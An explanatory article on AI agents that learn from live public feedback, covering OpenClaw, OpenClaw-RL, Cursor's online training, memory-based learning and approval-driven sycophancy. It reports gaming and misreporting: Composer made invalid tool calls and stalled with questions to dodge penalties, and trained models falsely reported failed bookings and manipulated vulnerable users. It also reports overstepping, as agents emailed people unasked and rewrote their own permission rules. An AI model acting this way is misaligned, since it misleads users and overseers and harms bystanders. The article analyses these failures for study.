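# Autonomous AI agents on the open internet that learn from human feedback

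## What an agent that learns from the public is

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as browsing, sending email, running code or paying for things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines agents as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight". An agent that learns from the public is one that has live access to the internet, acts without a person approving each step, and changes its later behaviour in response to the reactions of people its operator does not control. The operator is the person or organisation that set the agent running and can normally stop it.

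Each property comes in degrees. For approval, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) graded 30 widely used agents on a scale from level 1, where the user makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5, though a product could move up the scale when its user switched modes. Internet access ranges from reading pages to filling in forms and posting. The people outside the operator's control may be customers who chose to deal with the agent, or bystanders who never agreed to be affected by it.

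Feedback can be any human or environmental reaction that the agent learns from, such as a thumbs-up, a reply, a payment, or an error message. Learning here means a change in the agent that outlasts the conversation, so a chatbot that accepts a correction but starts the next conversation unchanged has not learned.

### The parts, and one turn of the loop

The model is the part that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use. A model cannot send an email or keep a record of a customer by itself. The surrounding software, which developers call a scaffold or harness, handles such tasks by assembling the text the model reads, running the model, carrying out any action the output specifies, and returning the result to the model as more text.

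Memory is text that the agent stores and reads later. Tools are functions the model can call. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something external, for example by editing a file or steering a drone. Accounts (an email address, a social media profile, a login at a cloud provider) let the agent act under a name and let people reply to it. A wallet (a payment card or the key to some cryptocurrency) lets the agent spend and receive money. Many agents have no wallet, and the definition does not require one.

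In a made-up example, a shoe shop uses an agent to run its social media account and bring visitors to its website. On Monday morning a timer starts the software, which gives the model its instructions, its memory file and last week's posts. The model drafts a post about a new boot, with a joke about the shop across the road, and the software publishes it before anyone at the shop has read it. By evening the post has three times the usual number of replies, most of them about the joke.

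The software can store those replies, and the model then adds a note to its memory file that jokes about the neighbour are popular. Or it can turn replies and clicks into a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. Either way, later posts have more about the neighbour and less about boots, even though the owner did not choose this and the shop across the road did not agree to take part.

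### Four routes from feedback to behaviour

Feedback can change an agent through its weights, its memory, the instructions it rewrites for itself, or selection among many agents.

Changing the weights requires a training run. The developer collects reactions, computes rewards from them, trains the model and deploys the resulting checkpoint, a saved version of the weights. The change reaches everyone who uses that version, and nobody can tell what changed by reading the file, which is a very long list of unlabelled numbers. Most operators cannot easily retrain a model alone. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so for a business that builds on one of these, retraining is largely the model developer's decision.

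Memory works faster and needs no training. OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal agent on one's own computer, stores memory in plain text files. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default rulebook for a new agent, calls for a daily log, a file of the owner's preferences and a long-term file of facts and decisions. Every few days, a scheduled job adds the useful parts of the log to the other files. The owner can read and correct all of these files. The template also keeps the long-term file out of group chats and allows updates to it only in private sessions with the owner, which limits what a stranger can add directly. But it doesn't restrict the daily log this way, so a stranger's remark could still reach long-term memory a few days later.

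An agent can also rewrite its own instructions, which differ from memories in that they govern what it does next time rather than record what happened. Under OpenClaw's template, an agent that has learned a lesson should update the rulebook or the relevant skill. A skill is a packaged set of directions, sometimes with code, for one kind of task. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) sorts the changeable files of an OpenClaw agent into capability (the skills), identity (persona, values and operating rules) and knowledge (facts, preferences and patterns the agent has learned). *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examined OpenClaw's code as of June 2026, found that the model can write the contents of the startup files that instruct it, though the host software still controls which files go into the prompt and how much room they get.

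Selection can change how a population of agents behaves without any individual agent learning anything. Suppose an operator starts fifty agents with slightly different instructions, keeps the five that earn the most or attract the most followers, copies those and shuts down the rest. After a few rounds, the surviving agents behave differently from the original fifty. The copies keep whatever won the public over, including tricks the operator never noticed. Skills could spread in the same way. ClawHub, the open marketplace for OpenClaw skills, had more than 40,000 entries by April 2026, according to *ASTELD* (2026). That figure shows that copying is easy, but it is not evidence that selection has already changed how agents behave.

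### Why the combination raises new concerns

An agent that learns from the public keeps changing after its developer tests and releases it, and its mistakes can affect people who never asked it anything. A fixed chatbot remains the same model the developer tested, and its mistakes affect the person who asked the question, who can ignore the answer.

Testing an AI system before release is hard even if the system never changes afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that a model often complies with harmful requests more readily as an agent than as a chatbot, so testing the model alone is not enough to assess the agent. An agent that has spent a month rewriting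 its memory and rules is also no longer the system that was tested on its first day. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* lists a tool in OpenClaw that lets the model change which model a session uses, so even the underlying model may differ from the one tested.

Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour after release that nobody chose. To detect it, an outsider needs a baseline for comparison, and often none is public. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents in the index disclosed no internal safety results, and only four had a safety document covering the agent rather than the underlying model.

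Bystanders are involved because an agent acts first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm. The people affected may also not realise that they are dealing with an AI. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default. Someone who replies to such an agent may be shaping its later behaviour without knowing it.

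Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page on which a Northeastern University research group introduces its agents, has a mild example. The profile of one agent, Mira, describes it cold-emailing everyone in the lab "before anyone told me to stop". (The agents or their collaborators wrote these profiles, so this is an anecdote and not a finding.)

Agents also fix such mistakes by learning. An agent that can store "do not email people who have not asked" should do better than one that can store nothing, and OpenClaw's template calls for that kind of record. But the same files store both good and bad corrections, and the basic mechanism doesn't distinguish between them.

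There is little evidence on agents that both learn from users and act on the open internet. Most evidence on learning from users comes from supervised products and simulations, while most evidence on harmful action online comes from agents whose weights stayed fixed. Findings from one group do not necessarily apply to the other.

### From WebGPT to OpenClaw

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from strangers on Twitter in 2016, but it could do little except talk. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI paper, raises the concern about agents that act. It describes training versions of the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow a link, find text on a page, quote a passage, scroll, go back or stop. Training used about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser and about 21,500 comparisons in which people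 judged pairs of answers. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. All this feedback came from people working on the project, not from the public.

Nakano and colleagues nonetheless considered what live web access might lead to. If the model could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Once the model had tried this, reinforcement learning (training by reward) would probably strengthen the behaviour, even if no human demonstrator had ever done it. This would be reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way the designers did not want. The researchers judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, because its few permitted actions did not include editing anything. They argued that the burden of proof for safety should rise as models become more capable, for web access during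 training as well as after it.

That restriction on actions has since gone. AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, let a user name an objective and up to five sub-goals, then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to split the work into tasks and carry them out one after another, searching the web and saving files as it went. It ran without constant prompting, but it got stuck in loops, repeated subtasks it had already tried and ran up bills, because every step required another paid call to GPT-4. One user set up a version called ChaosGPT with the goal of destroying humanity, but it got no further than looking up nuclear weapons and posting hostile tweets.

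The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as Warelay, and it took its present name at the end of January 2026. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. It connects a model of the owner's choice to messaging apps such as Telegram and Discord, and it keeps running when nobody is talking to it. According to Bau Lab, a timer prompts each agent about every half hour to check email, do maintenance or contact someone. The lab's agents installed their own email software. When a restart deleted files their browser needed, they reinstalled the files and wrote a script to prevent the problem from recurring.

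OpenClaw's default template lets an agent send messages and posts that its owner requested, but requires it to ask before taking any public or outbound action the owner did not request. The agent can edit the file that contains this rule. OpenClaw agents also post on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

### How many there are

No census counts agents that learn from the public. The nearest figures concern tools and web traffic.

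The best source on tools is Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, who collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting models to outside services. Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and general-purpose tools, such as those that control a whole browser or computer, rose from 41% to 50%. Servers, which are packages of tools, also became more able to make payments: 47 could do so in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

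Software and IT account for 67% of the tools and about 90% of server downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download data, and the counts may mostly reflect developers trying them out. The move from reading to acting looks real, but these numbers don't show how many agents are at work on a given day.

The traffic figures need careful reading because they come mostly from vendors that sell protection against bots or control over them. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) reports that agent traffic grew 7,851% in 2025, or roughly eightyfold. But agent traffic started from almost nothing, and in December it was still only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. The rest came from crawlers gathering training data and scrapers fetching pages for AI products. About 77% of agent activity was on product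 and search pages, and 2.3% was at checkout. These figures cover only HUMAN Security's own customers.

Larger figures usually cover all kinds of bots. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write for the internet company Cloudflare that "agent traffic" has pushed the non-human share of traffic past 50%, but their breakdown covers only crawlers, and 52% of crawler requests are for AI training. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports figures of 57.5% of webpage requests from Cloudflare and 53% of traffic from the French security group Thales. The article also includes an analyst's warning that there is no standard way to measure bot traffic. *terms.txt* (2026) makes the same objection to figures of 51% and 53% from the security firm Imperva, which do not isolate agents.

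Evidence from outside the industry is sparse. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, ran test websites between January and May 2026 and saw no clear visits from AI agents other than those they sent. Their sites were at a random address that few people or agents had any reason to visit, so this is only weak evidence that agents are rare.

### Where existing systems fall

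Few deployed systems fully have all four properties, judging by how familiar kinds of products work rather than by a count. Even Staufer and colleagues, who selected agents for autonomy, complex goals, the ability to change the environment, and generality, did not require them to learn from outsiders.

A personal assistant such as an OpenClaw agent can act for long stretches without approval and has live internet access. It interacts with outsiders through email and group chats, but it learns mainly from its owner. It learns through files, without changes to its weights.

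When a company retrains a coding product on its users' reactions, the product learns in the deepest way, because the feedback changes the model's weights. Cursor, a code editor, is the main example. But its users chose the product, its actions mostly stay inside their own projects and rarely involve bystanders, and the company decides what to release after each round of feedback.

A social media bot with a wallet, of which Truth Terminal is the best known, is the kind of agent most exposed to the public. Strangers reply to it all day, and some send it money. It is a weaker example of learning, because replies may influence its next post without permanently changing the bot. A human may also still approve its posts or hold the keys to its wallet.

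No technical barrier prevents one agent from having all four properties. An OpenClaw owner can combine them by giving the assistant a public account and a wallet, letting it post unasked, and having it keep notes on the replies. The assistant's memory and the instructions it writes for itself then take the place of retraining.

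## How live feedback changes an agent

Training needs numerical rewards, but *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that real interactions rarely produce them. People and computers mostly react to an agent in text, such as an error message or a description of what changed. The company that trains the model also typically has no access to the computer where the agent works. To change an agent's weights from live use, a developer has to get those reactions back to the training system and convert them into rewards.

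### From a reply to new weights

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets OpenClaw agents learn from live feedback. The model runs on a server instead of the user's computer. Each request from the user's agent software contains whatever has happened since the last one, such as the user's reply or the output of a command. The paper calls this the "next-state signal". The system treats it as evidence of how good the previous action was, so the user doesn't have to rate anything.

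Another language model, the judge, reads the agent's action and what followed, then returns a vote of +1, 0 or −1. The server can run the judge several times and use the majority vote as the reward. Under the judge's instructions, an action gets +1 if the user says thanks or moves on, or if a tool returns a result without an error. It gets −1 if the user asks for a correction or rephrases the request, or if the action causes an error. Unclear cases get 0.

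These rules are reasonable shortcuts, but they can all give the wrong result. A user who gives up and moves on can look like a satisfied one. A command that deletes the wrong file without returning an error looks like a success. When a user changes their mind, an answer that was fine when the model gave it gets a −1, because the instructions count every request for a change as negative.

A vote also doesn't show what the agent should have done, so the judge decides whether the reaction contains a useful correction and, if it does, writes a hint of one to three sentences. For example, "Thanks, looks good" produces a vote but no hint.

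Training then changes the weights to reduce a number called the loss. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. OpenClaw-RL computes a loss for each token of the agent's reply:

L = w_RL × L_GRPO + w_OPD × L_OPD

L is the total loss for that token. L_GRPO, the group relative policy optimization loss, comes from the vote, and L_OPD, the on-policy distillation loss, comes from the hint. The developer sets how much each loss counts with the multipliers w_RL (RL stands for reinforcement learning) and w_OPD, which are both 1 by default.

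GRPO normally needs several answers to the same question. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, then applies that score to every token in the answer. A live user sees only one answer, so OpenClaw-RL uses the vote as the score. A +1 makes the tokens in the reply more likely next time, and a −1 makes them less likely. To keep training stable, the formula stops rewarding further change once a token's probability has risen by 28% or fallen by 20% from its value when the model wrote the reply.

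In the OPD part, the server adds the hint to the original request and computes the probability the model would now give each token. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Training moves the student towards the teacher, so that the model later behaves as if it had been given the hint.

### One reply, worked through

Suppose an owner asks an agent how many people have signed up for an event. The agent answers "about forty" based on an old note, and the owner replies, "you should have checked the file first". The probabilities below are made up, but the calculation follows OpenClaw-RL's formula.

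The judge classifies the reply as a correction and votes −1. L_GRPO applies that −1 to every token in the agent's answer, so it discourages the polite opening and the correctly spelled name of the event along with the guess.

The judge also writes a hint: "Open the sign-up file before giving a number." Without the hint, the model had a 60% chance of starting with a direct answer and a 10% chance of starting with a call to the file-reading tool. With the hint, those chances become 10% and 70%. For each option, the server takes the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's:

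- direct answer: ln(0.10 / 0.60) = −1.79
- reading the file: ln(0.70 / 0.10) = +1.95

It limits both numbers to the range from −1 to +1, so one extreme hint can't change the model too much. It then multiplies each number by that option's share of the total probability the student gives to the four most likely tokens. If those four probabilities add up to 80%, the direct answer has a share of 0.75 and the tool call 0.125, so the final scores are −0.75 and +0.125. L_OPD therefore pushes the model strongly away from answering immediately and gently towards opening the file.

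The server produces three candidate hints. It keeps the one for which the teacher's likely tokens overlap most with the student's, since a hint that changes the model too much makes training unstable. After every 16 samples, the server runs a training step and loads the new weights. The owner can keep using the agent throughout.

The agent also has to learn when a lesson applies. Checking the file is useful when someone wants a headcount but wastes time when they want a joke. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) argues more generally that one user reply can imply several changes that suit different situations, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. OpenClaw-RL's formula has no term for when a lesson should apply, so the model has to learn that from the mix of examples.

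### The results came from simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested the system by having a language model, Qwen3-32B, play three users. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, with no bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens. A teacher wanted friendly comments, identified by phrases such as "well done!" The agent counted as having adapted once its first reply satisfied the user in three sessions in a row.

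When the three users shared one model, the full method took about 10.3 sessions on average to adapt, compared with 14.1 using the vote alone and 29.7 using the hint alone. With a separate model for each user, the full method took 15.0 sessions. Two memory tools, Mem0 and Cognee, took between 14.5 and 15.1 sessions whether or not the users shared a model. So training the weights clearly beat memory only when users shared a model.

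That is fast, but the preferences were easy to learn because they concerned style, a program could check them, and the simulated users never changed their minds. In one example, the agent's comment on a pupil's work changed from "Correct answer: 189 hours" to several lines of praise with emoji. This would pass the test even if the pupil's work was ordinary.

The system could run with real people, but Wang and colleagues name two problems to solve first. Misleading or malicious feedback could poison the model, and a model trained on one person's use may contain private information. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a similar setup behind an ordinary chat interface, in which new weights load into the running model while people use it.

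### Cursor trains on its customers' reactions

Cursor has used live feedback from real users to change its agent. Its results are evidence about a supervised product, not about autonomous agents on the open internet. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in early December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

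Cursor started with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

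Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does much more than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains it on live use. Each round has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
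3. It computes a change to all the model's weights and applies it.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

A round takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. The speed matters because reinforcement learning works best on data from the same version of the model that it is training. Older data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

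The post says that part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes, but it does not give the full formula. It reports two user reactions as measures of success, and both improved in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Waiting time also fell, by 10.3%. The test covered Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting where Cursor chooses the model.

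These gains are modest, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The description also suggests that kept edits and dissatisfied replies feed into the reward. If so, training should improve those numbers whether or not the code gets better in ways that users don't notice.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, one of which involved Composer's tool calls. Cursor originally threw out any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never earned a negative reward.

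The model could have learned to make broken tool calls without planning to, though Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Training penalised ordinary failures, which made them less likely, but it didn't penalise failures that included a broken call. Over many rounds, these unpenalised failures would make up a larger share of what the model did on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

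In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Some of these questions were useful, which made the problem harder to spot. But the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the rate of editing would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

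Tab had the same incentive by design. It received a reward of zero for showing nothing, because the company wanted it to show nothing when its confidence was low. For an agent that someone has asked to do a job, the same reward is a loophole, because the agent can avoid the risk of a negative reward by not doing the job.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to finish their work and will object when it cheats, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

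In Sequoia Capital's podcast transcript *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks to score better. Training in the real product removes the difference between the two environments. Live feedback also suits code because users complain quickly when a program crashes in front of them.

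But Cursor's own examples don't fit the argument very well. Cursor discovered the excess questions through monitoring, not user complaints. A programmer who gets one question can't tell that Composer is asking more of them across thousands of projects. With the broken tool calls, users may well have seen the task fail, but Cursor's software discarded those examples, so the users' annoyance never affected the reward.

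Models can cheat in simulations too, and the cheating can be detected there. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how a later model, given the task of rebuilding deleted features in a codebase, recovered one deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. It also decompiled Java code to reconstruct another piece of software. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring tools. As in live use, detecting the cheating required checking how the model got its score.

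The argument holds only for failures that users can see soon enough. Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole can go unnoticed in accepted code for months. Even if a bug appears after only a week, the company could have released more than 30 newer checkpoints by then. Cursor sells products for such problems. In *Bots for the last mile*, Lalkaka introduces one that monitors code changes for faults after release and another that looks for security flaws. There would be little need for either if users reliably caught these problems when they accepted an edit.

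Users may also reward a fault because they like it. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

An agent on the open internet has a further problem, because the person who sees it fail may not be the person whose feedback counts. If an agent is rewarded for satisfying its owner and gets results by pestering strangers, the owner sees the results but not the pestering, and the strangers' complaints might never enter the training data. Jackson and colleagues write that increasing the reward improves the model "by definition" if the reward captures what users want. That's true, but reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want, and for a public agent, other people's interests matter too.

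### Learning by writing things down

Operators who can't retrain a model can still let their agent keep notes. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes the basic method. After a failure, a second agent reads the record, works out the cause and writes a short lesson, for example that a request used the wrong date format. The software stores the lesson and, when a similar task comes up, gives it to the model along with the new request.

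In the sign-up example, the note might read, "When someone asks for a number that is in a file, open the file first." The note includes the condition for using it, which OpenClaw-RL's update could not do directly.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much an agent can learn this way. They work for The Memory Company and tested their own memory system, Spark. The agent handled 97 customer-service tasks for a fictional bank, four times each. A language model played the customers, and the agent could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation the agent wrote down a rule, but its weights never changed.

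An agent using Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as one without memory when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. On Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, such corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

This test is easier than it sounds because the agent met the same task again after receiving the answer. Even so, it solved only 22 of the 84 tasks that the Mistral agent without memory had never solved. The agent may not find or follow a note even when the note contains the right answer. The feedback was also perfectly accurate, unlike customers' feedback.

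Spark includes some sensible precautions. The agent cannot save rules in the middle of a conversation, so a mistake it is confident about doesn't go straight into memory. If it knows only that it failed, it can record what to avoid but not what to do instead.

### Weights and memory in the same test

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of learning using one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks. The tasks involved fixing software, using apps, running simulated science experiments and repairing database queries. Feedback came from the environment and automatic graders, not from people. To learn through memory, the agent just reread records of its earlier attempts.

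| How the agent learned | Average success |
|---|---|
| No learning | 28.8% |
| Weights only, from rewards (GRPO) | 37.0% |
| Weights only, from a teacher with extra information | 27.1% |
| Memory only, best version | 49.4% |
| Memory and GRPO, best version | 51.6% |

Memory did far better than retraining in Mirtaheri and colleagues' tests, while OpenClaw-RL found that retraining was as good or better. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. OpenClaw-RL taught a writing style, which affects nearly every sentence. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents needed facts about a particular codebase or database, which are easier to look up than to train in. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, on following instructions in an adversarial setting, in which updating the weights worked better. In both studies, learning from a teacher with extra information worked poorly by itself.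 It was the slowest method in OpenClaw-RL, and it scored lower than no learning at all in Mirtaheri and colleagues' tests.

Agents that could reread old attempts spent less time looking things up, which was usually good, but they also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a query first. In the last task of one run, none of the 16 attempts with memory ran a query, while all 16 without it did. Every one of these attempts failed, so the example shows the skipped check but not whether it hurt the results. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking. Memory can also weaken an agent's safety habits, which is a separate problem from lost accuracy.

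### When the agent edits its own instructions

According to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, an OpenClaw agent's SOUL.md file holds personality, tone and behavioural rules, its AGENTS.md file holds safety guidelines and conventions for memory, and other text files hold the agent's name and facts about the user. The agent reads these files at the start of every session, so a changed line can affect everything it does afterwards. A memory that the software retrieves only for similar tasks has a narrower effect.

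In an example from the personal blog Seeking Gradient, an entry in an agent's memory dated 17 February 2026 records a change to its instruction files so that it would act by default and ask for permission less often. According to another entry, the owner prefers the agent to handle tasks before asking. The example shows how a preference about convenience can become a general rule about permission, though it is only one person's setup and the owner seems to have wanted the change.

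Self-editing can also fail to fix anything. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) separates diagnosis, a written explanation of a failure, from repair, a later success on the same task. An agent can explain a mistake correctly, add a rule about it and still repeat the mistake. Someone who reads only the new rule would think the problem was solved.

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a model editing a skill without feedback can draw only on the existing text and what it already knows. Expert-written skills are valuable largely because they contain details the model doesn't know, and a rewrite that makes the text shorter or smoother may drop those details.

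### How the routes compare

| | Weights | Memory | Self-edited instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 1.5 to 5 hours per round at Cursor; every 16 samples in OpenClaw-RL | Usually the next session | The next session or a restart |
| Undoing a change | Load an earlier checkpoint | Delete the note and anything based on it | Restore an earlier copy of the file |
| Who it affects | Everyone using that checkpoint | One agent, or every agent that shares the memory | One agent, or everyone who installs a shared skill |
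| Inspection | Test the model's behaviour | Read the notes | Read the files and compare versions |

The text routes are faster partly because they skip steps. Tablan and colleagues list the drawbacks of changing weights: it requires training equipment, it risks making the model forget other things, and every update needs a new round of evaluation and safety checks. An agent that edits a text file avoids all three. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, Hermes, another agent program, adds a saved memory to the model's standing instructions from the next session. Cursor tests each checkpoint before release, but an edited file can take effect untested unless the operator sets up a test.

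A developer can undo a weight change by loading an earlier checkpoint, but this also removes anything useful the model has learned since. When an agent stores what it learns as text, a single change can be undone, provided that someone kept the old version. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* suggests putting the agent's files in git, which records each change and can restore earlier versions. Deleting a bad note may still not remove the mistake. Spark combines related notes into more general ones, so the mistake can remain in a summary after the original note is gone.

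A change to shared weights affects the most people. In OpenClaw-RL's joint test, feedback from a teacher who preferred warm comments trained the same model that the student was using. Memory stays with one agent in a default OpenClaw setup, but Spark shares each lesson with every connected agent, even across users and models. Tablan and colleagues found that Mistral and Claude agents each did better when they read rules the other had written, but a wrong rule could spread the same way.

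Text is much easier to inspect than weights, but reading it does not reveal everything an agent has learned. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' tests, the records were the agent's own past attempts and their results. None contained an instruction to stop checking the database, yet the agents checked it less.

Developers can also combine the routes. *Online Experiential Learning* extracts lessons from an agent's experience as text, trains them into the model's weights, and redeploys the improved model to gather more experience. A person can read and correct a lesson while it is still text, but can only test for its effects after training.

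## Why agents rewarded for approval learn to please and deceive

Approval works as a reward because the actions people approve of usually benefit them. People tend to be pleased when an answer is right or a booking goes through. But training raises only the expected approval, so an action that pleases someone without helping them is rewarded as much as one that does both. An agent trained on approval can therefore exploit gaps in what people know when they react, much as Composer exploited a gap in Cursor's software with its broken tool calls.

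### Where approval and benefit come apart

People can be mistaken, and someone who believes a false rumour may like an answer that confirms it. People can also be short-sighted: permission to skip a medical appointment feels good today and may cost a lot next year. And sometimes they can't see what the agent did. An agent that falsely reports cancelling a subscription gets its thumbs-up before the next bill arrives. Hidden actions matter more for agents than for chatbots, because a chatbot's whole answer is on the screen and most of an agent's work is not. (Some people also give false feedback on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

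Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far training moves a model once the reward favours agreement. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training on people's ratings. In the ideal case, the probability of answer y to message x after training is:

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

π_old is the probability before training, r is the reward, β is how hard the training pushes, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

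Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false belief 1% of the time, and that agreeing earns one point more than correcting it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^β, where β is how strongly training favours higher reward. With β = 1, the rate rises from 1% to 2.7%. With β = 5, it reaches 60%, so a rare behaviour can become the usual one if it earns more reward and β is large enough.

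Shapira and colleagues show that strong training can teach a model to agree even when the reward doesn't favour agreement on average, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many corrections with good scores. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the direction of the bias predicted whether training made the model agree more or less.

### Why the reward favours targeting

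Most people disapprove of being encouraged to gamble or steal, but their disapproval is enough to deter an agent only if the agent treats all users alike. In a hypothetical population, 2% of users raise their approval from 0.5 to 0.9 when an agent gives them harmful encouragement, while the other 98% lower theirs from 0.8 to 0.2.

| What the agent does | Approval from the 2% | Approval from the 98% | Average |
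|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages nobody | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.794 |
| Encourages everybody | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.214 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.802 |

Encouraging everybody loses 0.58, so training soon removes that behaviour. Encouraging only the 2% gains 0.008, making it the best of the three policies.

The agent can gain approval on average even if it sometimes misjudges which users are among the 2%. If q is the probability that a given user is one of them, encouragement changes expected approval by 0.4q − 0.6(1 − q) = q − 0.6, which is positive whenever q is above 60%.

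The operator would have trouble noticing. If each user gives one yes-or-no rating, a difference of 0.008 would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only with about 19,000 people in each group, and even then the operator would see approval going up.

### The founding experiment

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether such policies emerge from training on their own. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used only simulated users.

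The researchers trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it uses separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two answers to the same question. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations, and another language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on both groups, then started the next round with the new model.

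There were four settings:

- In therapy talk, users described a problem such as gambling or violent impulses and rewarded the model for supporting what they wanted to do.
- In booking, the model had a booking tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the error.
- In action advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.
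- In politics, users asked questions that revealed their own views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on keeping the inventory straight. When booking trips, the model claimed that failed bookings had gone through or tried to talk users out of the trip. In politics, it agreed with extreme views of every kind.

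Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only some users reward bad advice. User profiles described this group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent. Even when the group made up just 2% of users, the model learned to give them bad advice while giving everyone else good advice.

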